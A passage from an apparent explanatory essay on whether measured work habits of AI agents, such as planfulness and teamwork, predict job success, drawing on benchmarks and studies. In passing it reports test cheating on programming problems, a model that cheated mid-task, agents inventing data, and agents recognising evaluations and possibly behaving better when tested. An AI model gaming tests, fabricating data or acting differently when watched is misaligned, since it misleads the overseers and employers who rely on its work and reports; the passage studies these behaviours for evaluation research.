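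The method could still settle whether conscientiousness itself improves work, which hiring research has trouble testing. A psychologist can't make an employee more conscientious for a week and then have the same person repeat the work without remembering it. But researchers could run an agent on the same long tasks, with no memory of earlier runs, while the feature was strengthened, weakened or unchanged, and count how often it left out a required file. They would also have to check that the change had not affected the agent's problem-solving ability, for instance with short tasks that leave little room for carelessness.

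### Teammates of equal ability

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from November 2026, tries to measure teamwork separately from ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes its 240 tasks, which cover eight aspects of teamwork. An agent does each task first alone with all the information, then with a small team in which nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the agent can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure should come from how it works with others.

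All 18 models had clear weaknesses. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. They were much worse at other things:

- They passed 45 per cent of the tests in which a teammate became upset and withdrew.
- When a weaker model had cheated earlier in the task, they passed 81 per cent of the tests, compared with 97 per cent when they started the same tasks themselves.
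- When a teammate pushed for a bigger share in a negotiation, they reached the best deal for the team only 14 per cent of the time.

The deals they accepted were still worth 95 per cent of the best possible total on average, so the last figure makes the results look worse than they were. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a split worth 39 points but then gave in and accepted one worth 37. The shop agents that gave customers discounts also conceded after identifying the better deal.

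Wu and colleagues conclude that general capability explains much, but not all, of the teamwork score. Models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points in teamwork. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index but scored 76.5 and 65.3. Chance would not normally produce a gap this large between two given models, but the largest gap among many pairs tends to overstate the typical one.

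Conflict is the only aspect of teamwork on which models score worse as they get better at the others. Nemotron 3 Ultra had the second-lowest score overall but the highest on conflict, at 53, while Opus 5.5 scored 8. This is partly because an agent gets half credit for refusing a bad deal even if it never finds the best one. A single teamwork score would therefore be a poor guide for an employer who wants an agent to negotiate.

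The models ranked almost identically on two halves of the benchmark's tasks, with a reliability of 0.99, partly because their scores range so widely, from 19 to 82. Results on individual tasks are harder to predict. In one task, a supplier announced a price rise, and GPT-6 Astra placed an absent colleague's order in time, while Opus 5.5 protected only its own order. In another, Opus noticed that a patient with a latex allergy was in the wrong place on a colleague's surgery list, which Astra missed.

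### Whether a habit improves the forecast

None of the studies described here, including those by Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, has tested on real work what a measure of an agent's habits would add for an employer who already knows its general index score. Wu and colleagues say that before anyone uses their benchmark to choose models for a team, researchers must find out whether it predicts how much a model adds to other team tasks beyond its general capability.

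The closest result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that more planful models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38). On its own, planfulness would account for about 14 per cent of the variation in success. But newer models tend to be both more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and more capable. The study did not control for capability, so planfulness may explain much less of the variation once capability is taken into account.

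The formula for combining two predictors shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a capability score has a correlation of 0.8 with success, and so accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in success.

| Correlation between planfulness and capability | Variation explained by both | Gain from planfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 14 points |
| 0.2 | 69% | 5 points |
| 0.4 | 64% | less than 1 point |

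With the same correlation of 0.38, planfulness could be a useful second predictor or a useless one. The success figures are also rough because the models attempted different tasks and the study did not adjust for difficulty. The researchers also selected equal numbers of successful and failed runs where they could. If they calculated success from that selection, the figures understate the differences between models.

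A small gain across all models could still matter to someone choosing among the newest ones. In the middle row, capability accounts for 64 of the 100 units of variation, planfulness adds 5, and 31 remain unexplained. If the newest models' capability scores are only a quarter as widely spread, the 64 units shrink to 4. If those models still differ as much in planfulness, it accounts for 5 units out of 40, slightly more than capability does.

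To test this with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gain, researchers would need about 50 models, all measured on the same real work. The results reported so far for the Remote Labor Index and the teamwork benchmark have only four models in common: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The rank correlation between their scores on the two benchmarks is −0.4, which means nothing with only four models whose completion rates are so close. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also involve no teammates.

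Changing one habit in one model is probably a quicker way to find out whether that habit affects success. For example, researchers could compare an agent's success with and without a scaffold rule that requires it to write a plan before each stage. This would show whether planning helps, but not whether models that plan without being told are the better choice.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

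Ten agents that run on one model share most of their work habits, unlike ten people hired by a company. Suppose one person in ten and one model in ten have a habit of inventing data. The chance that ten people chosen independently all have the habit is one in ten billion, but for ten copies of one model it is one in ten. Measuring a model's habits before the work begins is therefore more valuable than measuring one applicant's, because the result applies to every copy.

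But copies of the same model can come to behave differently as they collect different memories, as Gemini's notes about software faults suggest. Agents also influence one another. The agents in the Village that believed in the 93 contacts might have worked sensibly if o3 had not been there. An employer can fix such problems without changing the model, by clearing an agent's memory or removing the agent that influences it.

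An agent's habits can change sharply with its instructions, settings or workload, so a habit measured in one set-up may not predict its behaviour in another. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, a clear instruction to stop and report faulty tests almost ended GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems. In the teamwork benchmark, more reasoning made most models better at taking the initiative, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on this fell from 52 to 27 per cent. It wrote more but read less of the team's shared files, so it missed problems that nobody had assigned to it. Three leading models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on a quiet working day but only 72 per cent on a busy one.

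Applicants can fake a questionnaire, and agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. By late 2025, agents in the Village often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, referred to the date "in this simulation". If agents are more careful when they think they are being tested, tests will make their work habits look better than they are on the job. Agents that mistake a real task for an exercise may also do careless things that affect real people.

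Developers can also remove a habit much faster than a person could lose one. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, GPT-5.1 was 2.65 standard deviations less planful than the average model, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 0.71 and 0.86 above average. Even versions sold under the same name can differ. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about one standard deviation above average, and the October 2024 version was about one below.
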